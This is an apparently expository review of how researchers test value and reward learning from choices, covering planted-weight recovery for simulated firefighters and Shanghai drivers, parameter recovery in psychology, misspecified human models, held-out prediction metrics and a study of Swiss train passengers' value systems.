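The driver with weights of two thirds for efficiency and one third for sustainability drives on the highway. If the program's first guess is 0.9 and 0.1, its simulated driver goes through the city centre. The real driver scores 0.3 lower than the simulated one on efficiency and 0.8 higher on sustainability. With a learning rate of 0.1, the efficiency weight drops by 0.03 and the sustainability weight rises by 0.08. After three such steps the weights are 0.81 and 0.34, and the simulated driver switches to the highway. Learning then stops because the two drivers now score the same. Scaled to sum to 1, the recovered weights are 0.70 and 0.30.

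If the program had started from equal weights, it would have matched the driver at once and returned 0.50 and 0.50. So when an agent always takes its best route, this procedure finds weights that reproduce the behaviour, but which weights it finds depends partly on where it starts.

### Firefighters

The first world is a burning high-rise. A simulated firefighter chooses among five actions: evacuating people, containing the fire, attacking it aggressively, preparing equipment, and finding out more about the building. The fire's intensity, the number of people inside, the equipment, and the firefighter's knowledge and health combine into 400 possible situations. In an earlier manuscript, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues reported 1,200 situations and seven actions, but the features listed there also combine into 400.

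The two values are professionalism, meaning good firefighting practice, and proximity, meaning saving as many lives as possible even under hard conditions. They often conflict. With a fire of intensity 3 (0 means no fire), equipment ready and poor knowledge of the building, evacuating people scores 0.4 on professionalism and 1.0 on proximity. Containing the fire scores 0.8 and 0.2. On that step alone, evacuating is the better choice if the weight on professionalism is below two thirds. An episode lasts 50 actions, and the agents choose with some randomness, favoring actions with better prospects.

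For each value, the learner first had to learn the grounding from 10,000 graded comparisons of trajectories drawn from a pool of 9,000. This was the harder part, because the scores follow rules that change with the situation (for example, attacking a fire is more professional when the equipment is ready). The learned scores contained visible errors. To test whether these errors mattered, the researchers combined the learned scores with each agent's planted weights and used the totals to order 1,000 random pairs of trajectories. The order matched the true one in 98.7% to 99.5% of pairs, depending on the agent. They treated totals within 0.04 of each other as ties, which affected fewer than 7% of the pairs.

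The researchers simulated six agents with planted weights on professionalism of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and repeated everything ten times. With the true grounding, the learner recovered every weight correctly to three decimals. With the learned grounding, it was off by at most 0.002. For example, it recovered (0.2, 0.8) as (0.201, 0.800). The full learned model, with both grounding and weights learned, ordered 99.2% to 99.6% of random pairs correctly.

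The learner also recovered the absolute size of the weights, though no rule forced them to sum to 1 (the pair (1.000, 0.002), for example, sums to slightly more). This is expected in theory when the agent is noisy and the learner already knows how consistent it is. Here, the same formula generated the random choices of both the real agent and the learner's simulated agent.

The researchers also report that the visit counts of the learned and original agents differed by less than 0.005 on average. That average covers 2,000 combinations of situation and action. If the counts add up to the 50 steps of an episode, the average count is only 0.025, so a difference of 0.005 would be a fifth of it. The weights are better evidence of success here than the counts.

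### Roadworld

The second world is an extract of the Shanghai road network with 714 road segments. A driver chooses one segment after another until reaching the destination. The three values are sustainability (low fuel use), comfort and efficiency (low travel time). A segment's penalty on each value is a fixed rate for its type of road, multiplied by its length. For example, primary roads are fast but uncomfortable, while residential streets are comfortable but slow and use a lot of fuel. These drivers always take the best route by their own weights.

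The grounding was easy to learn this time because each value depends on a single feature that the learner could see. The learned scores ordered 100% of the random pairs correctly, so any remaining error in the final models must come from the weights. The table gives the results for all ten planted drivers, with weights in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency. The largest error is the biggest difference between a planted weight and the recovered weight.

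| Planted weights | Weights returned | Largest error | Random pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.012, 0.011, 0.977 | 0.023 | 99.2% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 0.223 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.127, 0.695, 0.178 | 0.152 | 98.3% |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.009, 0.982, 0.009 | 0.018 | 99.8% |
| 0.33, 0.67, 0 | 0.286, 0.667, 0.047 | 0.047 | 99.6% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 0.141 | 97.8% |
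| 1, 0, 0 | 0.941, 0.004, 0.055 | 0.059 | 99.0% |
| 0.67, 0, 0.33 | 0.615, 0.007, 0.377 | 0.055 | 98.6% |
| 0.33, 0, 0.67 | 0.409, 0.017, 0.574 | 0.096 | 98.1% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 0.021 | 98.3% |

The difference in visit counts was exactly zero for every driver in all ten repetitions. Apart from ties, each learned driver took the same route as the original from any starting point in the network.

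The driver in the second row doesn't care about fuel, but the model wrongly learned a weight of 15% for sustainability and a weight for efficiency that is a third too low. The same model is still flawless as a route planner for this network. It correctly predicts how the driver would rank two random trips 95% of the time, which is the worst result in the table, although it would look excellent in most papers.

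Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues trace the mismatch to a correlation between values. Cars burn more fuel per kilometre on slow residential streets than on faster roads, so a route that saves time usually saves fuel too. The learner can therefore shift weight from efficiency to sustainability and still produce the same routes.

In the paper's own measurements, the driver who ignores sustainability and the driver who weighs all three values equally had almost identical average scores over 1,000 sampled trips: −6.798 and −6.796 on sustainability, −8.991 and −8.993 on comfort, and −4.819 for both on efficiency. The two evidently take nearly the same routes. If two sets of weights make the same route best, every mixture of them does too, and the weights returned for the first driver are not far from a half-and-half mixture of the two drivers' weights.

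Correlation probably isn't the whole explanation, because the firefighters choose with some randomness, while the Shanghai drivers always take the best route. The firefighters' action frequencies shift a little with every change in the weights, so a mismatch remains until the learned weights are nearly exact. Small changes in the drivers' weights don't affect their choices until another route becomes the best, so once the routes match, the learner gets no signal to keep adjusting. The study doesn't separate this effect from that of correlation. Giving the drivers some randomness, or making the firefighters perfectly consistent, would do so.

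In the last row of the table, the recovered weights for the driver with equal weights were almost exact, with no error above 0.021. Yet the model ordered only 98.3% of pairs correctly, the same as for a driver whose weights were off by up to 0.152. A likely reason is that the published weights are averages over ten runs. If one run overestimated the weight on sustainability and the next underestimated it, the errors would cancel in the average but still reduce each run's accuracy. Accuracy also varied more between runs for this driver than for any other. The paper gives the spread for accuracy but not for the weights, so this explanation can't be confirmed.

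### Where the test was generous

The biggest simplification is that the learner had access to the agent's policy and calculated exact visit counts from it, as the paper states. In a real application it would have to count visits in a finite number of recorded trips. This matters for the firefighters because moving the weight on professionalism from 0 to 1 raises an episode's average professionalism score only from about 4.26 to 4.89. When the researchers sampled 1,000 episodes from each agent, those averages typically varied by 0.03 to 0.06 between repetitions. A rough calculation suggests that a learner working from 1,000 recorded episodes, or 50,000 decisions, would miss the weight by roughly 0.05, or about 25 times the published error. With 100 episodes, the error would be about three times as large.

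If anything, the exact policy makes the road network result stronger evidence against weight recovery. The learner had the driver's policy for every road segment, whereas a real commuter would provide only one or two trips. The learner still couldn't recover the weights, and more driving by the same driver on the same roads wouldn't have helped.

The agents also chose by a weighted sum of the values, the only kind of model the learner could fit. They had no habits, held no values outside the list, and knew their surroundings perfectly. The experts' comparisons were calculated exactly from the true scores. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say it is unclear how far their results apply to real-world data, and they plan to look for a suitable dataset.

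### The same test in psychology

Cognitive scientists, who fit models to people's choices to learn about the mind, call this test parameter recovery. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, consider it a crucial part of any model-based analysis, to be done before reading much into the fitted values. If the recovered values correlate only weakly with the planted ones, or are systematically too high or too low, either the code has a bug (fairly likely, in their experience) or the experiment can't provide enough information.

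Their worked example uses two slot machines, one that pays out 20% of the time and one that pays out 80% of the time. A simulated player makes 1,000 choices and has two parameters. The learning rate sets how strongly each result changes the player's estimate of a machine, and the consistency parameter β works like β in the driver's choices. Wilson and Collins simulated 1,000 players with randomly drawn parameters, fitted the model to each one, and plotted the recovered values against the planted ones. The agreement was fairly good overall, but β was recovered well only between about 1 and 10. Outside that range, the learning rate was also recovered less accurately.

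Very large values of β are hard to recover because they all produce nearly the same behaviour. The Shanghai drivers are an extreme case, since an agent that always takes the best route effectively has an infinite β.

The data published for the ten Shanghai drivers are enough to plot the returned weights against the planted ones. The two correlate at 0.98 for sustainability, above 0.99 for comfort and 0.96 for efficiency. By the usual standards this is a success. *Increased generalisation in trait anxiety is driven by aversive value transfer*, a study of how anxious people generalise from bad experiences, reports good recovery for all its parameters, one of which reached only 0.75. But a high correlation mostly shows that a learner can tell a driver who cares a lot about fuel from one who cares little, and it can hide a large error for a single driver. The plot would also show that every weight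 planted at exactly zero was returned as a value above zero, a bias that is unavoidable if weights can't be negative.

Wilson and Collins also recommend checking for trade-offs between parameters. If the planted values are unrelated but the recovered ones are correlated, the model is offsetting an overestimate of one parameter with an underestimate of another. For the Shanghai weights, the errors can be compared instead, because planted weights that sum to 1 are already related. When the learner overestimated a driver's weight on sustainability, it nearly always underestimated the weight on efficiency, and vice versa. The errors on these two weights correlate at −0.99, while the errors on comfort are mostly small.

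In a study of real drivers, a researcher might learn the weights of a thousand commuters and find that those who care more about fuel care less about time. The learner could produce this pattern on its own, so the researcher could mistake it for a fact about the commuters. Wilson and Collins therefore ask researchers to report such trade-offs and suggest redesigning the experiment where possible.

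Psychologists are usually stricter than the value-learning study about how much data the learner gets. They tend to simulate the same task that their participants do, at the same length. In *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior*, for example, 200 simulated agents each made 200 choices in the same slot-machine task that people performed. How much the amount of data matters depends on the parameter. *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition*, a study of how people judge their own decisions, tested recovery with both 25,000 and 200 trials per simulated person. With 25,000 trials, all six parameters were recovered with correlations above 0.97. With 200, five stayed above 0.98 but the sixth fell to 0.85, a weakness that the larger simulation alone would not have shown.

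The choice of planted values matters too, because ten drivers on a regular grid of weights may not resemble any real population. *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters* studies choices between smaller rewards now and larger ones later. It drew 100 combinations of parameters from fits to real participants, which preserved any relationships between the parameters, and simulated each combination 100 times. Repeating the same agent separates a learner that is consistently wrong from one that is merely erratic, which an average over runs can't do.

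Parameter recovery assumes that the learner has the right kind of model, and model recovery tests that assumption. Researchers simulate agents from several rival models, fit every model to every agent, and count how often the best-fitting model is the one that produced the data. In the anxiety study, the two rival models each generated 120 simulated datasets. The procedure picked the correct model for 104 datasets from one and 101 from the other, so it assigned about one dataset in seven to the wrong model. In *How the self-concept structures social role learning*, the same kind of check with 200 simulated datasets identified the true model every time.

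Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues don't report a model-recovery test for their value learner, but one would be easy to set up. Half of the simulated drivers could choose by a weighted sum, and the other half by trying to avoid a bad score on any single value. If a weighted sum fitted both groups equally well, a good fit to real drivers would be no evidence that they trade values off in that way. Wilson and Collins note that successful recovery is a best case, because the process behind real behaviour is probably much more complicated than any model of it.

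### Putting a number on wrong weights

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues print planted and learned weights side by side and leave the reader to judge the gap. Comparing learners requires a number, and the common measures give quite different impressions of how well the weights were recovered for the driver who ignores sustainability, whose planted weights were (0, 0.33, 0.67) and learned weights were (0.148, 0.405, 0.447).

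Absolute error is the simplest measure. This driver's weights are off by 0.15 on average and by 0.22 at worst. But equal errors can have very different consequences. In the two-route example, an error of less than 0.01 can put a driver on the wrong route, while an error of 0.17 can make no difference. Absolute error also depends on the units of the scores, so comparing errors across two studies means little unless both used the same grounding.

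Cosine similarity treats each set of weights as an arrow and measures the angle between the arrows. It equals 1 if they point the same way, whatever their lengths, which makes sense if the choices carry no information about overall scale. For this driver it is 0.93, which should be compared with the 0.77 that a program would score by returning equal weights for everybody. Weights that can't be negative all point in broadly the same direction, so even poor estimates tend to score well above zero. With three values, equal weights can never score below about 0.58.

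Rank order may be enough for a researcher who only wants to know which value matters most. The learner ranked this driver's values correctly, with efficiency first, comfort second and sustainability last, and it got the order right for all six Shanghai drivers who had three different weights. But the order doesn't show that this driver gives sustainability no weight, and it is misleading when weights are equal. For the driver who cares about all three values equally, the learner put comfort first and efficiency last only because of small errors. Changing the units can also reverse the order.

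Correlation across agents, the measure psychologists favour, does not detect errors of scale. A learner that returned exactly half of every planted weight would still have a correlation of 1.

None of these measures accounts for how precisely the data could determine the weights. The choices of the driver who turned down the ring road and the valley road fit any efficiency weight from 0.625 to 0.692. The planted weight is 0.667, but a learner that returns 0.63 has done no worse than one that returns 0.66, because both fit the choices. A fairer score would depend on whether the learner reports the whole range, whether the range includes the planted weight, and how wide it is. For the Shanghai drivers, reporting the range would have replaced a misleading 15% for sustainability with something like "anywhere from zero to a third".

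### Agents who break the learner's assumptions

In the tests described so far, the learner's model of how the agent chooses has always been correct. Real people have false beliefs, look only a short way ahead, and make systematic mistakes, so some researchers plant a flaw in the agent along with the reward and leave it out of the learner's model.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested reward recovery from simulated agents with various kinds of irrationality, in randomly generated environments and a simulated car environment. One learner was given the correct kind of irrationality, and another always assumed a rational but slightly noisy agent. The wrong assumption hurt recovery far more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, an agent that looks at most four steps ahead moves through a grid with a nearby reward at the bottom and a more distant one at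 the top. The agent goes to the bottom because the top reward is more than four steps away. A learner that assumes the agent plans rationally infers that the top reward can't be much bigger. When the learner has the correct model of the flaw, irrational behaviour can be more informative than perfect behaviour, which reveals little about a reward.

No one will ever have a perfect model of a person, so it matters how quickly recovery gets worse as the model does. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies this with agents whose reward has a single unknown number. In the first experiment, the agent crosses a grid with lava in it. It can stop at a waypoint worth 1 or go on to a goal worth more, and the learner has to infer how much more. The agent slips and goes the wrong way on 30% of its moves.

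The planted flaw was overconfidence, meaning that the agent believed it slipped less often than it did. Such an agent is more willing to walk past the lava to reach the goal, so a learner that assumes the agent's beliefs are correct would tend to overestimate how much it values the goal. A second group of agents undervalued the future, which pushes them towards the waypoint and should make the learner underestimate how much they value the goal. In all three versions of the grid, the error in the recovered number grew smoothly with the flaw. The best predictor of the error's size was the gap between the agent's actual behaviour and the behaviour the learner expected, averaged over the situations the agent visits. Hong and colleagues measure this gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The size of the false belief was a poorer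 predictor, because the same belief changes behaviour more in some grids than in others.

The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's location from the behavior of simulated pilots who misjudged the engine's power or hadn't finished learning to fly.

Hong and colleagues then studied ten human players. The game set the landing pad's position, so the true answer was known even though the players were human, a rare middle case between simulated agents and real ones. People tended to allow too little for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the ten players and used it as the agent. The learner's model of the players began as a near-perfect pilot, and as the researchers gradually mixed in more of the imitation, the inferred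 pad position became steadily more accurate. This is encouraging, but the improvement was partly built in, because by the end the learner's model and the agent were the same program. The more informative result is that accuracy improved smoothly along the way. Researchers trying to improve a model of real drivers couldn't use the same method, because they wouldn't have the correct model to mix in.

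The theory behind these experiments is partly discouraging and partly encouraging. The discouraging theorem covers any environment with continuous actions, such as steering angles. For any dataset and any tolerance, however small, there is an agent whose behavior stays within that tolerance of the learner's model in every situation, but whose reward the learner infers with a squared error more than half of the largest possible. If the reward depends on a single number between 0 and 1, the error in that number is above 0.7.

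The agent that proves the theorem is very contrived. It behaves as the learner's model predicts, except that if its true number is almost zero, it very strongly favours a tiny range of actions around the one the learner happened to record. The range is so small that the agent's overall behaviour hardly changes. But the recorded action is then overwhelming evidence that the number is almost zero, and the learner misses this because its model doesn't include the exception. Hong and colleagues consider such an agent unlikely to turn up in practice, which seems fair, since the exception has to fit data that the learner hasn't collected yet.

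The encouraging theorem puts a ceiling on the average squared error:

average squared error ≤ (2 / c) × gap between actual and expected behaviour

The constant c measures how precisely the agent's choices determine the number, and the theorem requires it to be above zero. Roughly, this means that once a change in the reward has made an action less likely, further change in the same direction must not make it more likely again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which this condition fails, but their planted flaws mostly satisfied it.

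The theorem's upper bound on the error can be extremely large. The paper also bounds the behaviour gap caused by false beliefs about slipping. With five actions, rewards no larger than 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, that bound is 200 for an agent that thinks it slips 20% of the time instead of 30%, before any multiplication by 2/c. This is far too large to be reassuring. The theorem establishes that the upper bound on the error falls as the learner's model improves, but the experiments are better evidence that the error is small in practice.

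The result also assumes away the difficulty that arose with the Shanghai drivers. Hong and colleagues say they assume that only the true reward fits the data, because they regard the question of whether others fit as separate from theirs. Their error measure is the squared distance between the true and recovered numbers, and they acknowledge that a small distance need not mean similar rewards. When only one number is unknown, the learner can't shift weight from one value to another. If a driver never takes a second-best route, a range of weights makes the same choices equally likely, so c is zero and the ceiling disappears.

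A real commuter has several correlated values and also habits that the learner's model leaves out. The earlier example of the noisy driver suggests how these two problems would combine. There, a tiny chance shift in one choice frequency nearly halved the estimated efficiency weight, but more data would have averaged it out. A slight habit of sticking to the highway could shift the frequency by the same amount, and more data would not remove that shift.

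## Predicting choices that people made but the learner did not see

Researchers can't plant weights in real people such as commuters, so they test the learned weights on choices they hid from the learner. If the weights predict these choices well, the learner has probably picked up something about the person beyond the choices it saw. This is weaker evidence than recovering planted weights because, as with the Shanghai drivers, wrong weights can predict the same choices as the right ones.

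Researchers hide some choices from the learner to guard against overfitting. A learner with enough adjustable numbers can reproduce every choice in its training data, including the accidental ones, and then do badly on new choices. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes cross-validation, the usual procedure for small datasets. The researcher splits the data into, say, five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, repeats this until every part has been the test set once, and averages the results. Liang adds that a model with only a few parameters doesn't strictly need this. That describes a learner that fits two weights to a fixed grounding, but not one that also trains a neural network to produce the grounding or sorts people into groups.

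### Which choices to hide

Suppose 388 passengers each choose between two trains nine times. A researcher could hide everyone's ninth choice. The learner has then seen eight choices by each passenger, and the test shows whether that passenger's weights carry over to one more choice of the same sort.

The researcher could instead hide 40 passengers altogether. The learner then has to predict their choices from other people's weights, perhaps also using the hidden passengers' income or trip purpose, so this tests whether the learned values describe a population. If every passenger has their own weights, the learner also needs to see a few of each new passenger's choices before it can predict the rest.

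A harder test leaves a kind of option out of the training data, for example by training on connections with at most one change and testing on connections with two. This test comes closest to what people want from learned values, which is good choices in situations the data didn't cover.

The most common way to split the data is to shuffle all the recorded trips and hide a random fifth. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of how programs learn route and activity choices, warn that this is often inadequate because the same traveller, destination and nearby roads appear on both sides of the split. If a commuter's Monday trip is in the training data and her identical Tuesday trip is in the test, a program that has memorised the route will predict the Tuesday trip correctly without having learned anything about her values. They recommend holding out travellers,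 destinations, periods or whole road networks, depending on what the researcher wants to claim. They also recommend counting independent travellers or days when reporting how much data a model needed, since the forty turns of one trip are not forty separate pieces of evidence.

### Hits and probabilities

The simplest score is the hit rate, the share of hidden choices in which the person took the option that the model ranked higher. The hit rate does not reflect how confident the model was, but the log-likelihood does. To calculate it, the researcher takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the option the person took, and averages this over all hidden choices. The result is always zero or below, and closer to zero is better.

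The driver with weights of 2 and 1 takes the highway on 55 mornings out of 100 and the city centre on the other 45. Here is how three models would score on those mornings:

| Model's probability for the highway | Hit rate | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (a coin toss) | 50% | −0.693 |
| 55% | 55% | −0.688 |
| 99% | 55% | −2.078 |

The last two models have the same hit rate, but by log-likelihood the overconfident one is far worse than a coin toss. Weights of 46 and 23 would produce that model. The ratio between those weights is correct, so the model is wrong only about how consistently the driver chooses.

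The hit rate also gives only a coarse estimate of the exchange rate. Every efficiency weight below 0.727 gives the same hit rate on this pair of routes, while the log-likelihood also reflects smaller changes in the weights, provided the model has the right kind of noise. However, one very confident mistake can dominate the average log-likelihood.

Tran and colleagues recommend reporting both log-likelihood on held-out data and calibration, meaning that when a model gives options a 70% chance, people take them about 70% of the time. A model can identify the most likely choice correctly and still get the probabilities badly wrong, which matters to a planner who wants to know how many people will use a road.

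### Floor and ceiling

A hit rate of 80% means little unless we know what a trivial rule and the best possible model would have scored.

Random guessing between two options is right 50% of the time, but a trivial rule can do much better. In *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling*, Zhao and Liang (2022) found that about 80% of drivers took the shortest path on Shanghai taxi trips of fewer than 15 road links. They left these trips out because their models differed little on them.

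The ceiling on accuracy is below 100% because people are inconsistent. If a person chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, which economists call a logit model, and one option is better by 1, they take it with probability e / (1 + e), or 73%. A program that knew this person's weights exactly would still mispredict 27% of such choices. The last column gives the chance that the person answers the same question the same way twice.

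| Gap between the options | Best possible hit rate | Same answer twice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 53% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% |

Close trade-offs narrow down the weights most, but they also have the lowest ceiling on prediction accuracy. Hit rates will therefore be lower on a survey that is good for learning weights than on one full of obvious choices, which teaches the learner very little.

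Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, combine the floor and the ceiling in one number:

completeness = (error of a trivial rule − error of the model) / (error of the trivial rule − lowest achievable error)

In a test where every gap is 1, a coin toss is wrong 50% of the time, the true weights 27% and the learned weights 30%. The learned weights reduce the coin toss's error by 20 percentage points and the true weights reduce it by 23, so the model's completeness is 20/23, or 87%. Fudenberg and colleagues show why this matters by pointing out that 55% accuracy would be a striking success for predicting whether a stock will rise and a miserable failure for predicting the movement of a planet.

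A program called Table Lookup estimates the lowest achievable error by recording the best prediction for each distinct question in the training data and repeating it in the test. With enough answers to each question, no other rule that uses the same information can beat it. In tenfold cross-validation, Cumulative Prospect Theory, which describes how people value gambles and allows for misjudged probabilities, was 95% complete, even though its mean squared error of 67.38 looks bad on its own. The best model of how people make up random-looking sequences was only 24% complete.

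When a model is nearly complete, a better formula can't improve its predictions much, so researchers need new information, such as who is choosing and why. Low completeness means that the existing information contains patterns the model misses. Fudenberg and colleagues stress that completeness depends on which questions the experimenter asks, so it describes a model on a particular dataset.

Table Lookup needs many answers to the same question, which records of daily life rarely contain. Liang says that researchers can instead estimate the ceiling from the accuracy of a flexible machine-learning program, and that several who did so found economic models nearly complete, for instance in predicting choices between lotteries and average cooperation in repeated games. But the program may fall short of the true ceiling, which would make completeness look too high. Asking people a few questions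 twice would be a more direct check. If they gave the same answer only 61% of the time, and the gap between the options was about the same in every question, no model could predict much more than 73% of their answers.

If one train is faster, cheaper and more comfortable than the other, any non-negative weights predict the choice correctly. The score of random weights is a more demanding baseline than the trivial rule. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) uses a similar baseline for economic models, the average error over many parameter values drawn without looking at the training data. If random weights predicted 78% of hidden choices correctly and learned weights predicted 80%, the learner would have learned rather little.

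### Swiss train passengers

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) applies value learning to choices that real people made. The data come from a 2002 report by Vrtic and Axhausen on tilting trains in Switzerland. Each of 388 people stated nine times which of two train connections they would prefer, giving 3,492 choices. For each connection, the data include the travel time, cost, number of changes and headway (the time between one train and the next). These are single choices on paper, so they don't test whether the method can learn from a sequence of decisions.

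The researchers assumed that time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort guided the choices. They grounded time efficiency in travel time and cost efficiency in cost. A connection counted as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter headway. If it was better on only one of the two, which happened in 28% of cases, they let the learner decide which connection was more comfortable.

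The researchers generated the comparisons for each value from these rules, without any statements from passengers about comfort, and trained one neural network per value to reproduce them.

One approach aims to describe a society by a few value systems, each shared by a group of people, and defines three measures. The discordance dⱼ is the share of the pairs compared by person j that a model and the data, or two models, rank differently. If one ranks a pair as tied, they agree only if the other does too.

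coherence of a value = 1 − average over people of dⱼ(grounding of that value)

representativeness = 1 − average over people of dⱼ(value system of j's group)

conciseness = the smallest average over people of dⱼ(one group's value system, another group's value system), among all pairs of groups

Coherence is 1 if the networks reproduce every comparison on every value. Representativeness is the hit rate on people's actual choices. Conciseness measures how different the two most similar groups are, and is zero if two groups would make identical choices. To balance representativeness and conciseness, the researchers divided conciseness by (1 − representativeness), a ratio adapted from the Dunn index, a measure of clustering.

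The algorithm alternates between two steps. It first puts each passenger in the group whose weights best predict their choices. It then adjusts the networks and every group's weights to fit the members better and to push the two most similar groups apart. A penalty grows whenever the networks fail to reproduce the value comparisons, so the grounding takes priority over the fit. Because this procedure can settle on a poor solution, an outer loop keeps several candidate solutions and randomly changes some of them, for example by moving passengers or adding a group. The researchers ran the algorithm with a maximum of 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 9 or 12 groups, with ten random starts each, and it always used the maximum.

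| What the researchers fitted | Hit rate | Coherence (time, cost, comfort) |
|---|---|---|
| One value system, after fixing the grounding | 75.0% | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| One value system, learned together with the grounding | 80.7% | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Three value systems, learned together with the grounding | 84.5% | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| One value system, without priority for the grounding | 89.5% | 0.64, 0.90, 0.95 |
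| Three value systems, without priority for the grounding | 86.4% | 0.92, 0.79, 0.90 |
| One neural network with no values in it | 96.4% | about 0.5 or lower |

The paper describes no split between training and test choices, so the table shows only how well each model fits the choices it learned from. The perfect coherence scores show that a network can learn an easy rule like "a shorter trip is more time-efficient" from the travel times, but not that passengers understand comfort as the researchers do.

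This matters most for the 96.4% in the last row, from which Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues infer that people's preferences are too complex for a weighted sum of simple values. Memorisation could produce the same number, though their inference may still be true. They note that no two passengers compared the same pair of connections. If every connection appeared only once, a flexible enough network could give each one a score that matched the recorded choice, even if passengers had chosen at random. The networks had roughly 2,700 adjustable numbers for 3,492 choices. A true hit rate of 96.4% would also require very consistent passengers, with the scores of the two trains typically differing by more than 3.

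The economics paper *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) addresses this problem by proposing to report a model's restrictiveness alongside its completeness. *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes restrictiveness as a test of how well the model can approximate made-up datasets. If a model fits almost any made-up data, its fit to the real data is weak evidence for it. Applying this test to the Swiss study would mean shuffling the passengers' answers and refitting every model.

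The improvement from one group to three needs the same caution, because the algorithm uses a passenger's nine choices to pick their group and then scores the group on the same nine choices. If passengers chose by coin toss and the three groups' predictions were unrelated, the best of the three would still match about 64% of a passenger's choices on average, compared with 50% for a single value system. Real passengers don't choose at random, so the effect should be smaller here, but the whole improvement is only 3.8 percentage points. Assigning each passenger to a group using six choices and testing on the other three would show how much of the improvement is real.

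The researchers chose three groups partly by judgement. Two groups gave the best Dunn ratio but a hit rate of only 81.5%, so they preferred three, which had a conciseness of 0.429 and a Dunn ratio of 2.77.

The weights are hard to interpret. The single value system put 99% of its weight on comfort, which would mean that Swiss passengers hardly care about time or money. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that the weight is so high because the learner was free to decide what counted as comfortable in 28% of cases. In those cases, the comfort network could rate the faster or cheaper train as more comfortable if people chose it, so the learned measure of comfort partly reflected whatever passengers preferred.

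The first two rows of the table also show this. In both, the networks reproduce the researchers' rules perfectly, but the hit rate is 5.7 points higher when the learner can adjust the grounding to suit the choices. Getting the order right on each value does not determine the sizes of the gaps, and the learner adjusts those sizes to fit the choices better.

### Did the groups match the purpose of the trip?

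The survey also recorded income, whether a car was available, and whether the trip was for commuting, shopping, business or leisure. The learner never saw this information, so the researchers could use it to check whether the learned groups made sense. It is the only evidence in the study independent of the choices used for fitting. The figures are averages over ten runs.

| Group | People | Weights (time, cost, comfort) | Hit rate | On business | Shopping | Average income |
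|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.92 | 86.5% | 6% | 9% | 75,090 |
| Time | 88 | 0.70, 0.04, 0.26 | 79.7% | 23% | 3% | 84,128 |
| Cost | 38 | 0.05, 0.89, 0.06 | 81.6% | 3% | 16% | 69,294 |
| Everyone | 388 | | 84.5% | 9% | 8% | 76,508 |

The group differences that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues report are what one would expect. Business travellers are 143% more common in the time group than overall, and shoppers are 92% more common in the cost group. Passengers in the cost group also have lower incomes and are less likely to have a car.

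The survey included about 37 business travellers, and around 20 of them were in the time group, where random allocation would put about 8. Chance would almost never produce a difference that large. But the cost group contains only about 6 shoppers, where random allocation would put about 3, and chance alone would produce at least 6 about one time in twelve. The researchers say that the pattern held across all ten runs. This shows that the algorithm is stable, but it adds no evidence about shoppers because every run used the same people.

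A passenger's group is also a poor predictor of why they are travelling. Nearly half of the business travellers are outside the time group, more than three quarters of the time group are not travelling for business, and leisure is the most common purpose in all three groups.

So the check gives good evidence that the learner found a real difference in how much passengers care about speed, weak evidence for the link between shopping and cost, and almost none for the particular weights. A learner that gave the time group a weight of 0.5 or 0.9 on time would probably have sorted much the same people into it. It is also unclear whether this is a difference in values. Employers usually pay for business trips, so a traveller who ignores the fare may care about money as much as anyone else.

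### Weighted sums against neural networks

For decades, transport researchers have fitted weighted models, called discrete choice models, to people's choices. More recently, they have compared these models with neural networks on held-out trips.

Zhao and Liang used GPS traces from 10,609 Shanghai taxis over six days in April 2015, within an area of 712 road links. They kept 24,470 longer trips, split them at random into five parts for cross-validation, and trained on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 trips. Their main model is a form of inverse reinforcement learning in which neural networks represent both the reward and the driver's policy. They compared it with several other models, including two standard weighted ones. Path size logit chooses among five candidate routes, and recursive logit chooses one road link after another.

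The neural model predicted routes significantly better than both weighted models, and it was still the best when tested only on destinations missing from the training data. The weighted models hardly improved with more training data, which is normal for models with few parameters. A simpler neural network that only imitated the drivers' turns did much worse than the others on new destinations when trained on 100 or 1,000 trips, but it roughly caught up when trained on 10,000.

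However, part of the advantage may come from the information the models were given and the routes they could choose. When Zhao and Liang replaced the weighted sum in path size logit with a neural network but kept the same inputs and the same five candidate routes, the predictions barely improved. The weighted sum therefore did not limit accuracy on that task, and they suggest that the fixed list of candidates may have. Their main model depended heavily on information about the destination, such as the remaining distance. Without it, the average difference between predicted and actual routes rose from 0.228 to 0.829, on a scale where 0 means identical, and many predicted trips went in circles. Tran and colleagues object to declaring a neural network superior when it was given the destination, map images and personal history and the linear model was not. They also don't regard success on new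 destinations as proof that the learned reward would hold in another city.

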